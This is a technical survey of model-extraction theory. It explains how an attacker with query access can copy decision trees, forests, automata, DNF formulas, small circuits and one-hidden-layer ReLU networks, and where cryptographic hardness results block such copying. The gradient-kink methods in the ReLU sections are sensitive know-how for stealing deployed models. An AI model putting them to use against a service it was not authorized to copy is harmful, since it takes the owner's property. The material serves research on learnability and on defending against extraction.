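The Fourier copy can be badly wrong if real inputs are far from uniform. In 1993, Nader Bshouty found an algorithm that avoids this problem by producing an exact copy, if the attacker can also ask equivalence queries. In an equivalence query, the attacker submits a copy, and the server either confirms it or returns a counterexample.

Bshouty's copy is an AND of several parts. Each part belongs to an anchor, which is an input where the target outputs 0, and consists of an OR of terms. With bits written as 0 and 1 again, the copy starts with no parts, which makes it the constant 1. The attacker then responds to each counterexample in one of two ways:

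- If the copy outputs 1 and the target 0, the counterexample becomes a new anchor. Its part has no terms yet and outputs 0 everywhere.
- If the copy outputs 0 and the target 1, some anchor's part outputs 0 on the counterexample. The attacker flips bits of the counterexample to match that anchor, one at a time, keeping each flip only if the target still outputs 1. When no further flip is possible, the attacker adds a term that requires the remaining differences from the anchor.

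For "if x₁ then x₂ else x₃", the first counterexample might be 000, which becomes the first anchor. The next might be 111. Flipping its first two bits gives 001, where the target still outputs 1, but flipping the third bit as well changes the output to 0, so the new term is x₃. For the counterexample 110, flipping either 1 changes the output to 0, so the new term is "x₁ and x₂". The copy is now wrong on 101, which becomes the second anchor, and two more counterexamples complete the part of the formula built from that anchor. The result is "(x₃, or x₁ and x₂) and (not x₁, or x₂)", which agrees with the tree on every input.

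Polynomially many counterexamples are enough. Flipping a bit that the current leaf's path does not test leaves the input in the same leaf, so the final term contains only conditions from that path. Each leaf that outputs 1 therefore contributes at most one term per anchor. A similar argument shows that no two anchors lie in the same leaf. With 50 leaves that output 1 and 50 that output 0, there are at most 50 anchors and 2,500 terms.

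Real servers do not answer equivalence queries, but Angluin showed that random testing can replace them. The attacker draws inputs from the distribution on which the copy must be accurate, queries the server on them and compares its answers with the copy's. Any disagreement is a counterexample. If the attack runs at most T tests of ln(T/δ)/ε inputs each, the probability that any test passes a copy with error above ε is at most δ. For the tree with 100 leaves, 50 bits, 1% error and 99% confidence, each test takes 1,245 inputs. The tests take about 3.2 million queries in total, and the bit flips take at most another 3.2 million.

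Random testing produces only an approximate copy, so it does not contradict the hidden-string tree example. The method works for any distribution the attacker can sample from and needs only labels from the server.

### Random examples alone

An attacker who sees only random examples has a much harder task. The best algorithm known for arbitrary distributions, which Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and David Haussler published in 1989, takes time N^O(log s) for a tree with s leaves on N bits. In November 2026, Vardi proved in *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* that this running time is close to optimal under a strong form of the learning with errors (LWE) assumption. LWE is the problem of telling slightly noisy linear equations modulo q from random ones. Vardi assumes that no algorithm solves it for n unknowns in subexponential time, 2^o(n). Many cryptographic uses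 of LWE require only that no algorithm solves it in polynomial time.

The proof starts from an encryption scheme by Oded Regev. The secret key is a vector s of n numbers modulo q. The public key is a list of noisy equations, each consisting of a random vector a and the number a·s plus a small error. To encrypt a bit, anyone can add up a random subset of these equations to get a vector u and a number w close to u·s. If the bit is 1, they then add about q/2 to w. The key's owner decrypts by computing w − u·s, which is near 0 if the bit is 0 and near q/2 if it is 1.

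Anyone with the public key can therefore produce labelled examples of the decryption function, with a ciphertext as the input and the encrypted bit as the label. A learner that predicted the bits of new ciphertexts would break the encryption. It would also solve LWE, because its accuracy would show whether the public key consists of genuine noisy equations or random values. With random values, the ciphertext contains almost no information about the bit, so the learner would be right only about half the time.

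Adam Klivans and Alexander Sherstov had already used this argument in 2009 to prove another class hard, but it does not apply directly to small trees, because decryption depends on every coordinate of u. Vardi solves this by cutting the vector u into blocks and replacing each block with a table of its products with every possible block of the secret key, which makes the input much longer. For instance, if q = 7 and a block is the single number 3, its table lists 3a mod 7 for a = 0 to 6, which is 0, 3, 6, 2, 5, 1, 4. If the secret number for that block is 4, decryption always reads the entry for a = 4, here 5. The entries change from one ciphertext to the next, but the positions that decryption reads depend only on the key. Anyone can compute the tables without knowing those positions.

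Decryption now reads w and one entry from each table. Longer blocks mean fewer tables, but a block of length t needs a table with q^t entries. Vardi also rounds the entries to a few bits, which is safe because the two possible results of decryption are almost q/2 apart. The target then depends on only K of the N input bits, so a tree with at most 2^K leaves can compute it.

If K is about log N, the tree has at most N leaves, and the encryption can have n unknowns, where n is on the order of (log N)²/(log log N)². Any learner running in time N^o(log N/(log log N)²) would then solve LWE in time 2^o(n). Ehrenfeucht and Haussler's algorithm takes N^O(log N) time, so the exponents differ only by a factor of (log log N)². The result also covers improper learners. A weaker assumption, that LWE takes more than 2^O(n^β) time for a single β between ½ and 1, is enough to rule out a polynomial-time learner.

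An attacker who can choose queries can copy these same targets in polynomial time, because a function of log N unknown bits is a small junta. The attacker can vary one table entry and hold the rest fixed, even though no real ciphertext would produce such an input. The proof does not extend to this attacker, because someone with only the public key cannot compute the answers to arbitrary queries. So, if Vardi's assumption holds, trees under arbitrary distributions can be copied in polynomial time with chosen inputs but not without them.

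Ciphertext tables are highly structured inputs, and Vardi leaves open whether trees are also hard to learn from uniformly random examples. The existing evidence that they are is the bound for statistical query algorithms.

### Finding a small tree is hard even with queries

The Fourier search returns the sign of a weighted sum of parities, and Bshouty's algorithm returns an AND of ORs of ANDs, so neither label-only method returns a tree. Someone who wanted a readable copy might prefer a tree no larger than the original. Koch, Strassle and Tan (2023) proved in *Properly learning decision trees with queries is NP-hard* that no efficient algorithm can always find one, even approximately, unless every problem in NP has an efficient randomized algorithm.

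Koch and colleagues start from vertex cover, the problem of finding a smallest set of vertices in a graph that touches every edge. They turn a graph with n vertices into a function of n bits, one per vertex, which outputs 1 when exactly two bits are 1 and their vertices are joined by an edge. A tree can test the bits for the vertices of a cover one by one, and if all of them are 0, the function must output 0. A smaller cover thus gives a smaller tree. The difference in tree size is initially too small to measure reliably, so they amplify it by adding more copies of the input bits. They also identify a small set of inputs on which every tree that is too small must make mistakes, which extends the result to approximate copies.

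The construction uses only the graph's edges, so answering queries does not require knowing a smallest cover. Earlier proofs for random examples encoded the hard problem's solution in the target, so a learner could have recovered it by making queries.

The problem stays hard even if the learner is given the complete target as a tree and the input distribution. The model's owner would also have trouble finding the smallest tree, so this kind of hardness does not protect the model. *Superconstant Inapproximability of Decision Tree Learning* (2024) extends the hardness result to copies that may be larger than the target by any constant factor. The problem is much easier on uniform inputs. Koch and colleagues cite an algorithm by Blanc, Lange, Qiao and Tan that uses queries to find a tree in almost polynomial time, poly(n)·s^O(log log s).

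### Forests and explanations

Many practical models combine the outputs of many trees. Tramèr and colleagues did not attack such ensembles but suspected that they would be harder to extract. The Fourier search still works if a forest returns the average of its trees' outputs. Each Fourier coefficient of the forest is the average of the trees' corresponding coefficients, so the absolute values of the forest's coefficients sum to at most the number of leaves in the largest tree. An attacker can therefore approximate the forest on uniform bits as efficiently as a single tree. This guarantee does not apply to a forest that returns only the majority label.

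*From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) shows how to extract forests exactly using counterfactual explanations. A counterfactual is the nearest input that would receive a different prediction, such as the loan application with the smallest change that would have got it approved. The attacker starts with a box that contains every input and asks for the label and the counterfactual of its centre. If the centre is (0.5, 0.5) and the counterfactual is (0.5, 0.4), the attacker cuts the box at 0.4 along the second feature and repeats the process on the two pieces. If a piece contains no counterfactual, every input in it has the same label.

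Establishing that last answer from labels alone could take exponentially many queries, and the answer lets the attacker be sure that the copy is exact. For the hidden-string tree, the counterfactual of any "no" input is the secret string. However, the method makes the strong assumption that the server will find the exact nearest counterfactual inside any box the attacker names. Khouna and colleagues used an integer-programming solver for this.

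In experiments on single trees, the attack needed orders of magnitude fewer queries than path finding. For forests trained on COMPAS, a criminal-justice data set with five features, the number of queries grew more slowly than the number of nodes, because large forests are highly redundant.

The worst case gets much worse with more features. If n thresholds are spread evenly over p features, the bound on the number of queries is on the order of (n/p)^p. Khouna and colleagues proved that no other method based on dividing up the input space has a better worst-case guarantee relative to an attacker who already knows the model. Even a very simple forest can require many queries. For example, if 21 trees each output a different input bit and the majority decides the label, any division of the inputs into boxes with constant labels needs at least 352,716 boxes, one for each way of choosing the 11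 bits that form a bare majority. The attack makes at least one query per box, even though the forest is just a linear classifier with equal weights.

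## Logical formulas, automata and small circuits: how far chosen inputs reach

A deterministic finite automaton reads a string one symbol at a time and moves between a fixed number of states. The current state and the next symbol determine the next state, and the automaton outputs "yes" if it finishes in an accepting state. Its paths can merge and loop, whereas the branches of a decision tree never meet again after they split, so an automaton can be much more compact than a tree. For example, two states are enough to compute the parity of any number of bits, while a tree for the parity of n bits needs 2^n leaves.

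### Recovering an automaton state by state

In 1987 Dana Angluin published L*, an algorithm that recovers automata from label queries and counterexamples. The attacker can't see the states, but two strings must lead to different states if adding the same ending to both produces different answers. L* records the answers in an observation table whose rows are strings and whose columns are endings. Each entry is the server's answer on the row's string followed by the column's ending. Each state found so far has one representative string, and the table also has rows for these representatives extended by one symbol.

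Suppose the hidden automaton has two states and outputs "yes" on bit strings with an odd number of 1s. The attacker starts with the empty string as the only representative and the empty ending as the only column. The server answers "no" on the empty string, "no" on 0 and "yes" on 1. The row for 1 matches no representative, so 1 must lead to a new state and becomes its representative. Two more queries, on 10 and 11, complete the table:

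| String | Answer | State |
|---|---|---|
| empty | no | A (representative) |
| 1 | yes | B (representative) |
| 0 | no | A |
| 10 | yes | B |
| 11 | no | A |

Every row now matches a representative, so the attacker can read off the automaton, in which a 0 leaves the state unchanged and a 1 switches it. With five queries, the attacker has built a copy that is correct on strings of every length.

Larger automata need more columns. If the target outputs "yes" when the number of 1s is a multiple of three, the strings 1 and 11 both get "no", so the first copy merges them into one state. The counterexample 111 exposes the mistake, because adding a 1 to the string 1 gives "no", while adding a 1 to 11 gives "yes". The attacker adds the ending 1 as a second column, which separates all three states.

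Strings with different rows lead to different states, so a target with k states can produce at most k different rows. Each counterexample leads to at least one new row, so at most k − 1 are needed. The number of label queries is polynomial in k and the length of the longest counterexample. Random testing can supply the counterexamples if an approximate copy is enough, as with Bshouty's algorithm for trees. An exact copy can still require exponentially many label queries, because an automaton with n + 2 states can compute the hidden-string function.

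### Why the attacker needs malformed strings

In the late 1980s, Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant proved that automata are hard to learn without queries, assuming that at least one of several problems is hard, such as factoring certain large numbers or inverting RSA encryption. Vardi later adapted their argument to trees. The learner's target is a decryption function, so learning it would break the encryption.

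An automaton reads its input only once and has little memory, whereas decryption has to go over the ciphertext repeatedly. One solution is to repeat the ciphertext many times in the input, so that the automaton reads a new copy for each pass. All the random examples then consist of identical copies, but an attacker with queries can also send strings whose copies differ. A small automaton can't check whether the copies agree, so it can't reject these malformed strings, and L* can learn from its answers.

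Angluin and Kharitonov's *When Won't Membership Queries Help?* (1991) showed that ANDs of automata are hard to learn even with queries, under the same assumptions. This is because several automata can check the copies together, each comparing a few positions, and the AND of their outputs is "no" on every malformed string. A single automaton also becomes hard to learn again if the server accepts only strings from a suitable restricted set.

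The proof requires stronger encryption than Kearns and Valiant's, because an attacker who can query a decryption function can have chosen ciphertexts decrypted. Cryptographers call this a chosen-ciphertext attack, and Moni Naor and Moti Yung had recently built an encryption scheme that resists it. Angluin and Kharitonov used refinements of that scheme to prove that several other classes are hard to learn even with queries. These include general Boolean formulas, constant-depth threshold circuits, and nondeterministic automata, which may have several possible moves at each step and accept if any sequence of moves does. An AND of three formulas that each use each variable only once is also hard, although a single such formula is easy to learn with queries.

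### DNF formulas on uniform inputs

How hard a DNF formula (an OR of ANDs) is to steal depends on its number of terms as well as the input distribution. An automaton can evaluate the formula by reading the bits in order and tracking which terms could still be true. With m terms and n bits, it needs at most (n + 1)·2^m states. For 100 bits, this bound is 12,928 states with seven terms but more than 10^17 with 50. L* can therefore copy formulas with about log n terms in polynomial time, under any distribution that the attacker can sample.

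*On the Hardness of Learning Regular Expressions* cites proofs that random examples without queries are not enough to learn DNF formulas once the number of terms grows with n, however slowly. One of these proofs assumes that sparse noisy parities are hard to learn. *Tight Bounds on Proper Equivalence Query Learning of DNF* (2011) proves that, for formulas with about log n terms, counterexamples cannot replace queries if the attacker's copies must also be DNF formulas.

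In 1994, Jeffrey Jackson found an efficient method for copying DNF formulas with polynomially many terms when the copy only has to do well on uniformly random bits. The Fourier search for trees relies on a few large coefficients that describe the whole tree, which DNF formulas may lack. Jackson showed that one parity weakly correlated with the formula is enough. For any s-term formula and any weighting of the inputs, some parity has a positive or negative correlation with the formula of size at least 1/(2s + 1). With three terms, that parity or its opposite agrees with the formula at least 57% of the time.

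To see why, let p be the probability that the formula is true under the chosen weights. If p is below s/(2s + 1), the constant "no" has the required correlation, and constants count as parities of no bits. Otherwise, at least one of the s terms is true with probability at least p/s, which is at least 1/(2s + 1). The formula is true whenever that term is, so its correlation with the term's 0–1 indicator equals the probability that the term is true. As in the analysis of trees, the indicator is an average of parities, some with a minus sign, so at least one of those parities is at least as strongly correlated with the formula as the indicator is.

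Jackson combined this fact with boosting, a technique that builds an accurate predictor from many weak ones:

1. Use the Fourier search to find a parity that correlates with the target under the current weights, which are uniform at the start.
2. Increase the weight of the inputs on which the parities found so far do badly.
3. Repeat for a number of rounds on the order of s²·log(1/ε), and output the majority vote of the parities.

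The Fourier search still works after reweighting because a parity that correlates with the target f under weights w corresponds to a large Fourier coefficient of w·f on uniform inputs, and the attacker can compute w·f at any point with one query. Nobody knows whether DNF formulas are efficiently learnable from uniformly random examples alone. The best known algorithms take quasipolynomial time, meaning n raised to a power of log n, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than 2^n.

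### Signed inputs make chosen points useless

If strong one-way functions exist, queries do not make polynomial-size DNF formulas any easier to learn under arbitrary input distributions. Angluin and Kharitonov proved this using digital signatures, which can be built from such functions. The owner of a secret key can sign any message, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. Nobody without the secret key can sign a new message, even after seeing signatures on many others.

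Their construction takes a formula φ(x) and adds two inputs, a signature y on x and a step-by-step record z of the computation that checks the signature. The new formula is true only if φ(x) is true, y is a valid signature, and z is a correct record. The record keeps the formula simple because checking each step involves only a few bits, so a large AND of small checks can verify the whole computation. This produces an AND of ORs, and exchanging true and false gives the corresponding result for DNF formulas.

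Random examples come with valid signatures and records. But if the attacker flips one bit of x, the signature is no longer valid, and the server returns 0 whatever the value of φ. The Fourier search and Bshouty's bit flips both depend on comparing the target's outputs on related inputs, so neither reveals anything about φ.

Angluin and Kharitonov turned this into a proof about every efficient algorithm. Suppose some algorithm could learn signed formulas with queries. Someone with only random examples of φ could generate a pair of keys, sign the examples and run the algorithm on them. If the algorithm queried an example it had already seen, they would return the known label, and otherwise they would return 0. The 0 could be wrong only if the algorithm had forged a signature. The algorithm would therefore learn φ from random examples alone, so polynomial-size DNF formulas are either easy to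 learn from random examples or hard to learn even with queries. Other assumptions, such as the hardness of sparse noisy parities, rule out their being easy to learn from random examples.

This is consistent with Jackson's result because almost no uniformly random string contains a valid signature, so the constant 0 agrees with a signed formula on almost all inputs. It is also consistent with the result for short formulas, because checking a signature takes far more than log n terms. The proof depends on a distribution that the attacker can't sample without the secret key. Angluin and Kharitonov left open whether queries help with DNF formulas when the attacker can sample the distribution.

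### Regular expressions are shorter than automata

Programmers use regular expressions to describe text patterns, such as valid phone numbers. Every regular expression has an equivalent deterministic automaton, and L* learns these automata efficiently with queries. But *On the Hardness of Learning Regular Expressions* proves that, if DNF formulas are hard to learn, no efficient method can learn regular expressions under arbitrary distributions, even with queries.

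The proof translates each term of a DNF formula into a pattern with one symbol per variable. If a dot stands for either bit, "(x₁ and not x₃) or x₂" becomes "1.0 or .1.". A formula with m terms on n bits gives an expression of length about m·n, so an efficient learner for short expressions would also learn DNF formulas.

L* does not help because its running time depends on the number of states, which can be exponential in the length of the expression. For example, a short expression can require the twentieth symbol from the end to be a 1. To check this, a deterministic automaton must remember the last 20 bits, which takes 2^20 states, or about a million. Fisman, in *Inferring Regular Languages and ω-Languages*, makes a similar point about extending L* to more compact representations. The algorithm relies on the states matching the different ways a string can continue.

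The same set of strings can thus be easy or hard to learn, depending on how size is measured for the class. The table shows the results for each representation when its size is at most polynomial. All the "hard" entries depend on assumptions such as the hardness of factoring or of learning sparse noisy parities.

| Representation | Random examples, any distribution | Chosen queries, any distribution | Chosen queries, uniform bits |
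|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic automata | Hard | Easy | Easy |
| Nondeterministic automata | Hard | Hard | Open |
| Regular expressions | Hard | Hard | Open |
| Regular expressions with AND or NOT | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| DNF formulas | Hard | Hard | Easy |

In 1993 Kharitonov proved that Boolean formulas are hard to learn on uniformly random bits, even with queries. Regular expressions with an added AND or NOT operator can express any Boolean formula at a similar size, so they are also hard to learn in this setting.

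### Turning a circuit lower bound into an attack

Constant-depth circuits with parity gates are more expressive than DNF formulas. They have polynomially many AND, OR, NOT and parity gates, arranged in a fixed number of layers, and each gate can take any number of inputs. Circuits of this kind without parity gates can be learned on uniform bits from random examples in quasipolynomial time. *Learning Algorithms from Natural Proofs* (Carmosino, Impagliazzo and colleagues, 2016) gave the first learning algorithm for circuits that include parity gates, and it uses queries.

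They started from proofs by Alexander Razborov and Roman Smolensky in 1987 that small circuits of this kind cannot compute certain functions. The proofs contain an efficient test that takes the complete table of a function's outputs. It rejects every function that a sufficiently small circuit of this kind can compute, and accepts at least half of all functions. Applying the test directly to the target f would require all 2^n outputs and would give only a single verdict. Carmosino and colleagues apply it to a much shorter table built from f:

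1. Draw a random string z of about n² bits and choose L sets of n positions in it, such that any two sets share at most log L positions. Entry i of the table is f applied to the bits of z in the i-th set. A small circuit can compute each entry from its number i by selecting the right bits and applying f. The test therefore always rejects this table, though it accepts a random table at least half the time.
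2. Replace the entries with random bits one at a time, starting from the end. The probability of acceptance rises from 0 to at least ½ over L replacements, so at least one of them raises it by 1/(2L) or more. At that entry, the test can help to guess the true value from the earlier entries.
3. To predict f(x), write x into the positions of that entry's set and keep the rest of z fixed. The entry is now f(x). Each earlier entry depends on at most log L bits of x, so it has at most L possible inputs, and the attacker queries all of them in advance. The copy looks up the earlier entries, fills in the rest at random and runs the test. If the test rejects the table, the copy outputs the random bit it used in place of f(x), and otherwise it outputs the opposite.

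This guess is right only slightly more than half the time. Carmosino and colleagues therefore run the procedure on a function that combines the values of f on many inputs. Even a weak prediction of the combined function lets them reconstruct f on almost all inputs, using Goldreich and Levin's search.

The running time is polynomial in L, so the attacker wants the shortest table on which the test still works. For circuits with d layers, the test works for sizes up to about 2^(k^(1/(2d))), where k = log L is the number of input bits. The circuit's size is polynomial in n, so k must be about (log n)^(2d). The resulting L is quasipolynomial in n but enormous at practical sizes. With n = 1,000 and d = 2, ignoring constants, L is about 2^10,000, far more than the 2^1,000 possible inputs.

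According to Goldberg and colleagues, this is still the only known way to learn the class. It remains open whether random examples could replace the queries, even in subexponential time.

### Pseudorandom functions with few queries

A learner for a class can also break any pseudorandom function in it, because the learner can predict the function's values at new points, which nobody can do for a truly random function. The 2016 learner therefore takes quasipolynomial time to break any pseudorandom function that constant-depth circuits with parity gates can compute. This does not show that the class can be learned in polynomial time. *Strong Pseudorandom Functions in AC0[2] in the Bounded-Query Setting* (Ball, Ducros and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier constructions in the class that resist attackers up to some quasipolynomial running time, if problems such as factoring are hard even for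 subexponential-time algorithms.

Their own candidate is meant to resist attackers with much more computing time but a limited number of queries. The secret key is an invertible binary matrix A and a binary vector b. The function computes Ax + b modulo 2, splits the result into blocks, applies a fixed DNF formula to each block and outputs the parity of the results. Without b, the input 0 would give the same output for every key. An earlier design of this type lacked the final parity and had a large Fourier coefficient as a result, which made it easy to break with chosen queries.

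Ball and colleagues conjecture that no subexponential-time attack can break the function with fewer than a certain quasipolynomial number of queries. They prove that a learner built on Carmosino and colleagues' plan needs at least as many queries as the underlying test, so getting below this limit would take a better test or a more compact way of building the table. They also show that the function resists several other known types of attack, but they do not reduce its security to an established problem. In a July 2026 revision, they prove that polynomially many queries are enough for an attack in a smaller class that allows a parity gate only at the output, so no such function exists there.

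The evidence of hardness is stronger for logarithmic-depth circuits with two-input gates. *Pseudorandom Functions in NC1 from LWE/LPN/CDH* (Ding, Jain and Komargodski, 2026) constructs pseudorandom functions in that class from the standard learning with errors problem. If that problem is hard, no polynomial-time attacker can copy every circuit in the class, even if the attacker chooses the queries and needs only an approximate copy on uniform inputs.

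## ReLU networks with one hidden layer: reading the units off the kinks

A ReLU network with one hidden layer computes

f(x) = a₁·ReLU(w₁·x + b₁) + … + a_h·ReLU(w_h·x + b_h),

where ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Each of the h hidden units has a vector w_i of d weights, a bias b_i and an output coefficient a_i. A unit outputs 0 on one side of a flat boundary, where w_i·x + b_i = 0, and rises linearly on the other side. Between boundaries, the whole network is linear. The boundaries can divide the input space into as many as 2^h regions, but an attacker does not have to visit them all, as with the boxes of a decision tree. There are only h boundaries, and each extends across the entire space, so almost any line crosses all of them.

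### What a kink reveals

As x moves along a straight line, w_i·x + b_i changes at a constant rate, so it crosses zero once, unless the line is parallel to the unit's boundary. The output along the line therefore consists of straight segments joined at kinks, and each kink marks one unit switching on or off.

The gradient of f is the vector of its slopes in the d coordinate directions. Within a region, it equals the sum of a_i·w_i over the units that are on. Crossing the boundary of unit i adds or removes that unit's term, so the gradient jumps by a_i·w_i or −a_i·w_i. The attacker measures a gradient by querying a point and d neighbours, each with one coordinate slightly changed.

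Take f(x₁, x₂) = 2·ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) along the line (t, 0):

| Part of the line | Units that are on | f near the line | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| t < 0 | None | 0 | (0, 0) |
| 0 < t < 1 | ReLU(x₁ + x₂) | −x₁ − x₂ | (−1, −1) |
| t > 1 | Both | x₁ − x₂ − 2 | (1, −1) |

The gradient jumps by (−1, −1) at t = 0 and by (2, 0) at t = 1. Each jump is one unit's weights times its output coefficient, and the position of the kink gives the bias. For example, the boundary with weights (2, 0) that passes through (1, 0) is 2x₁ − 2 = 0. The attacker cannot separate the coefficient 2 from the weights but doesn't need to, because 2·ReLU(x₁ − 1) equals ReLU(2x₁ − 2). The attacker still has to find only the sign of each output coefficient.

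The attacker can locate a kink by bisection, repeatedly halving an interval and keeping a half whose ends have different gradients. This takes one step per bit of precision. Jagielski and colleagues devised a shortcut that needs a constant number of queries for an isolated kink. The attacker extends the straight segments at the two ends of an interval until they meet, then queries the meeting point. For example, between t = −1 and t = 0.5, the segments 0 and −t meet at t = 0, where the server returns the predicted value, 0. If the values don't match, the interval contains more than one kink, and the attacker then splits it.

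This check occasionally passes by accident. Between t = −1 and t = 3, the end segments 0 and t − 2, when extended, meet at t = 2, where f is 0 but has no kink. Comparing the gradients on the two sides of the point reveals the mistake, because they are equal.

### Which side of the boundary is on

The direction of the bend gives the sign of the output coefficient a_i. The slope along the line increases at a kink if a_i is positive and decreases if a_i is negative, whether the unit is switching on or off. In the example, the slope falls from 0 to −1 at t = 0, so that unit's coefficient is negative, and rises from −1 to 1 at t = 1, so that unit's coefficient is positive.

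But the kink does not show on which side the unit is on. The functions −ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and −ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) have the same boundary and bend by the same amount there. They differ only by a linear function, because

ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z

for every number z. Trying both orientations of every unit would take up to 2^h attempts.

Daniely and Granot (2021), in *An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extracting a Three-Layer ReLU Network*, avoid this search by adding a linear term to the copy. The attacker picks any orientation for each unit. Every wrong choice causes an error that is linear over the whole input space, and the sum of all these errors is a single linear function (plus a constant), which d + 1 queries determine. If the attacker wrongly picks −ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) in the example, then at (2, 0) the recovered units add up to 2 while the server returns 0. Two more queries show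 that the difference is always −x₁ − x₂. The copy is then

ReLU(2x₁ − 2) − ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) − x₁ − x₂,

which agrees with the target everywhere.

Jagielski and colleagues recover the true orientation instead. They find a point where every unit's input is zero and move from it in a direction that changes only one unit's input. In the example, both inputs are zero at (1, −1), and changing x₂ affects only the unit with input x₁ + x₂. The output is 0 at (1, −1) and (1, −2) but −1 at (1, 0), so the unit is on when x₁ + x₂ is positive. Every unit has such a direction only if the weight vectors are linearly independent, meaning none is a linear combination of the others.

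Without independence, the orientation may not even be a fact about the function. For instance, the sums

ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) + ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(−x₁) + ReLU(−x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

are equal everywhere, because the three weight vectors add up to zero. No query could distinguish the two networks, and a thief has no reason to care which one is on the server.

### From four threshold units to any number of ReLUs

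The idea of finding hidden units one at a time predates ReLU networks. Baum (1990), in *Polynomial Time Algorithms for Learning Neural Nets*, studied networks of threshold units, which output 1 if their weighted input exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. As with a linear classifier, the attacker bisects between two inputs with different labels to find a point where the label changes, which must lie on some hidden unit's boundary. The attacker then takes small steps away from that point, searching again after each one, to collect enough points on the same boundary to solve for the unit's weights.

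Baum proved that labels alone are enough to copy networks with four hidden units in polynomial time, to within any chosen error. With more units, several boundaries can pass between the same pair of inputs, and the search may repeatedly find some of them but never the others. Baum and Lang tested how often this happens in *Constructing Hidden Units using Examples and Queries*. On random networks with 200 input units and 200 hidden units, they found at least 197 hidden units in each of five trials, and the copies were right on at least 98% of inputs.

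They also attacked a network with 200 units that computes the parity of 200 bits. They found only 46 of the units, yet the copy was 99.7% accurate. Each unit tests whether the number of 1s exceeds a threshold, and a random string has about 100 of them, so units with thresholds far from 100 almost never affect the answer.

With ReLU units and numerical outputs, the attacker can see slopes as well as boundaries. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) considers a server that also returns gradients, which some methods use to explain a model's predictions. One gradient reveals all the weights of a linear function. For a ReLU network, the paper's algorithm finds each kink along a random line by bisection, then determines the orientations by solving 2h linear equations. The number of gradient queries does not depend on the input dimension d.

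The proof assumes that the units have no biases and that the weight vectors are linearly independent, so there can be at most d units. Independence also makes the bisection reliable, because each set of active units produces a different gradient. Two points on the line with equal gradients therefore have no kink between them.

The kinks also have to lie within the range searched and far enough apart to separate. If the line is x = u + t·v, with u and v drawn from a Gaussian distribution, the probability that a given unit's kink has |t| > l is at most 2/(πl). For 100 units, searching from t = −6,400 to t = 6,400 misses at least one kink with probability at most 1%. A similar bound covers the probability that two kinks are too close to separate, and it weakens as the units' weight vectors get closer to parallel.

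Jagielski and colleagues allowed the network to have biases and, in practice, replaced gradient queries with estimates from ordinary outputs, which the server returned as 64-bit numbers. Their attack uses on the order of d·h queries. No general method can use far fewer, because the network has about d·h parameters and each query returns only a fixed number of outputs.

They tested it on networks trained to recognize handwritten digits. A network with 12,500 parameters took about 150,000 queries, and the copy gave the same label on all 10,000 test images. With 100,000 parameters, the attack took about 1.2 million queries and the labels agreed on 99.98% of the images. The remaining errors occurred because roughly one gradient estimate in 10,000 was wrong. A single wrong weight also spoils the estimate of that unit's bias, which affects the unit's output on every input. Keeping the recovered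 weights fixed and training the rest of the copy to correct such errors extended the attack to networks with 400,000 parameters, with 99.31% agreement.

Daniely and Granot proved that exact recovery is possible for any number of hidden units, even more than d, if the network is in general position. They quantify general position with a margin, γ. Along each coordinate axis, for example, neighbouring kinks must be at least γ apart, no kink may be farther than 1/γ from the origin, and no two segments may lie on the same straight line. The bisection relies on this last condition instead of linear independence, and the linear term accounts for the orientations. The attacker doesn't need to know the number of units in advance.

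Networks that violate general position for every γ form a set of measure zero, so randomly drawn weights avoid it with probability 1. The toy network above violates general position because the boundary x₁ = 1 never meets the x₂ axis. A tiny random change to its weights would fix this. Daniely and Granot show that adding independent noise of size at most 2^−d to every weight of any network gives it a usable margin with probability at least 1 − 2^−d. The number of queries grows only with log(1/γ), so it stays polynomial even if γ is exponentially small, but an attacker must then measure positions and outputs to correspondingly many digits.

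### Kinks that almost coincide

The general-position condition excludes networks like this one, which has a single input:

ReLU(x − 3) − 2·ReLU(x − 3.005) + ReLU(x − 3.01).

A ReLU network with one hidden layer can output 0 everywhere except for a narrow bump that rises from 0 at x = 3 to 0.005 at x = 3.005 and falls back to 0 at x = 3.01. Bisection fails on this bump because the gradient is 0 at both ends of the search range and almost certainly at the midpoint too, so the attacker can't tell which half contains the kinks. For a bump of width η at an unknown place, finding any non-zero output takes on the order of 1/η queries. Since η can be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of queries is enough to copy every such network exactly.

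If success means a small average error, the constant 0 is a good copy of the bump, as it was for the hidden string. For Gaussian inputs, the bump's mean squared output is at most about 3 × 10^−8, wherever the bump lies. *Efficiently Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks From Queries* (Chen, Klivans and Meka, 2021) proves that an attacker can reach this weaker goal for every network with one hidden layer.

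Their theorem writes the target as

F(x) = s₁·ReLU(w₁·x + b₁) + … + s_h·ReLU(w_h·x + b_h),

where each s_i is 1 or −1, each weight vector has length at most R, and each bias is at most B in absolute value. For any ε and δ, their algorithm outputs a network F′ with one hidden layer such that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

E[(F(x) − F′(x))²] ≤ ε,

where the average is over inputs x with independent standard Gaussian coordinates. The number of queries and the running time are polynomial in d, h, R, B, 1/ε and log(1/δ). The weight vectors may be dependent, nearly parallel or identical, and there may be more units than input dimensions.

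The bump also shows why the bounds include R and 1/ε. Multiplying the network by η^(−3/2), which is 1,000 for η = 0.01, makes the mean squared output of a bump near the origin roughly constant, however narrow it is. Finding the bump still takes about 1/η queries, so the bound on queries must grow with the size of the weights. If the weights are bounded, a bump that contributes an error of ε has a width polynomial in ε, so the number of queries needed to find it grows as a power of 1/ε. For linear classifiers, by contrast, chosen queries reduce the dependence to log(1/ε).

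The table compares these results, leaving out constant factors in the query counts.

| Source | Hidden units | Server returns | Assumptions | Queries | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baum | 4 threshold units | Labels | None on the weights | Polynomial | Approximate |
| Milli and colleagues | Up to d ReLUs | Outputs and gradients | Independent weights, no biases | h·log(h/δ) | Exact |
| Milli and colleagues | Up to d ReLUs | Outputs | Independent weights, no biases | d·h·log(h/δ) | Exact |
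| Jagielski and colleagues | Fewer than d ReLUs | 64-bit outputs | Independent weights | d·h | Exact, apart from numerical errors |
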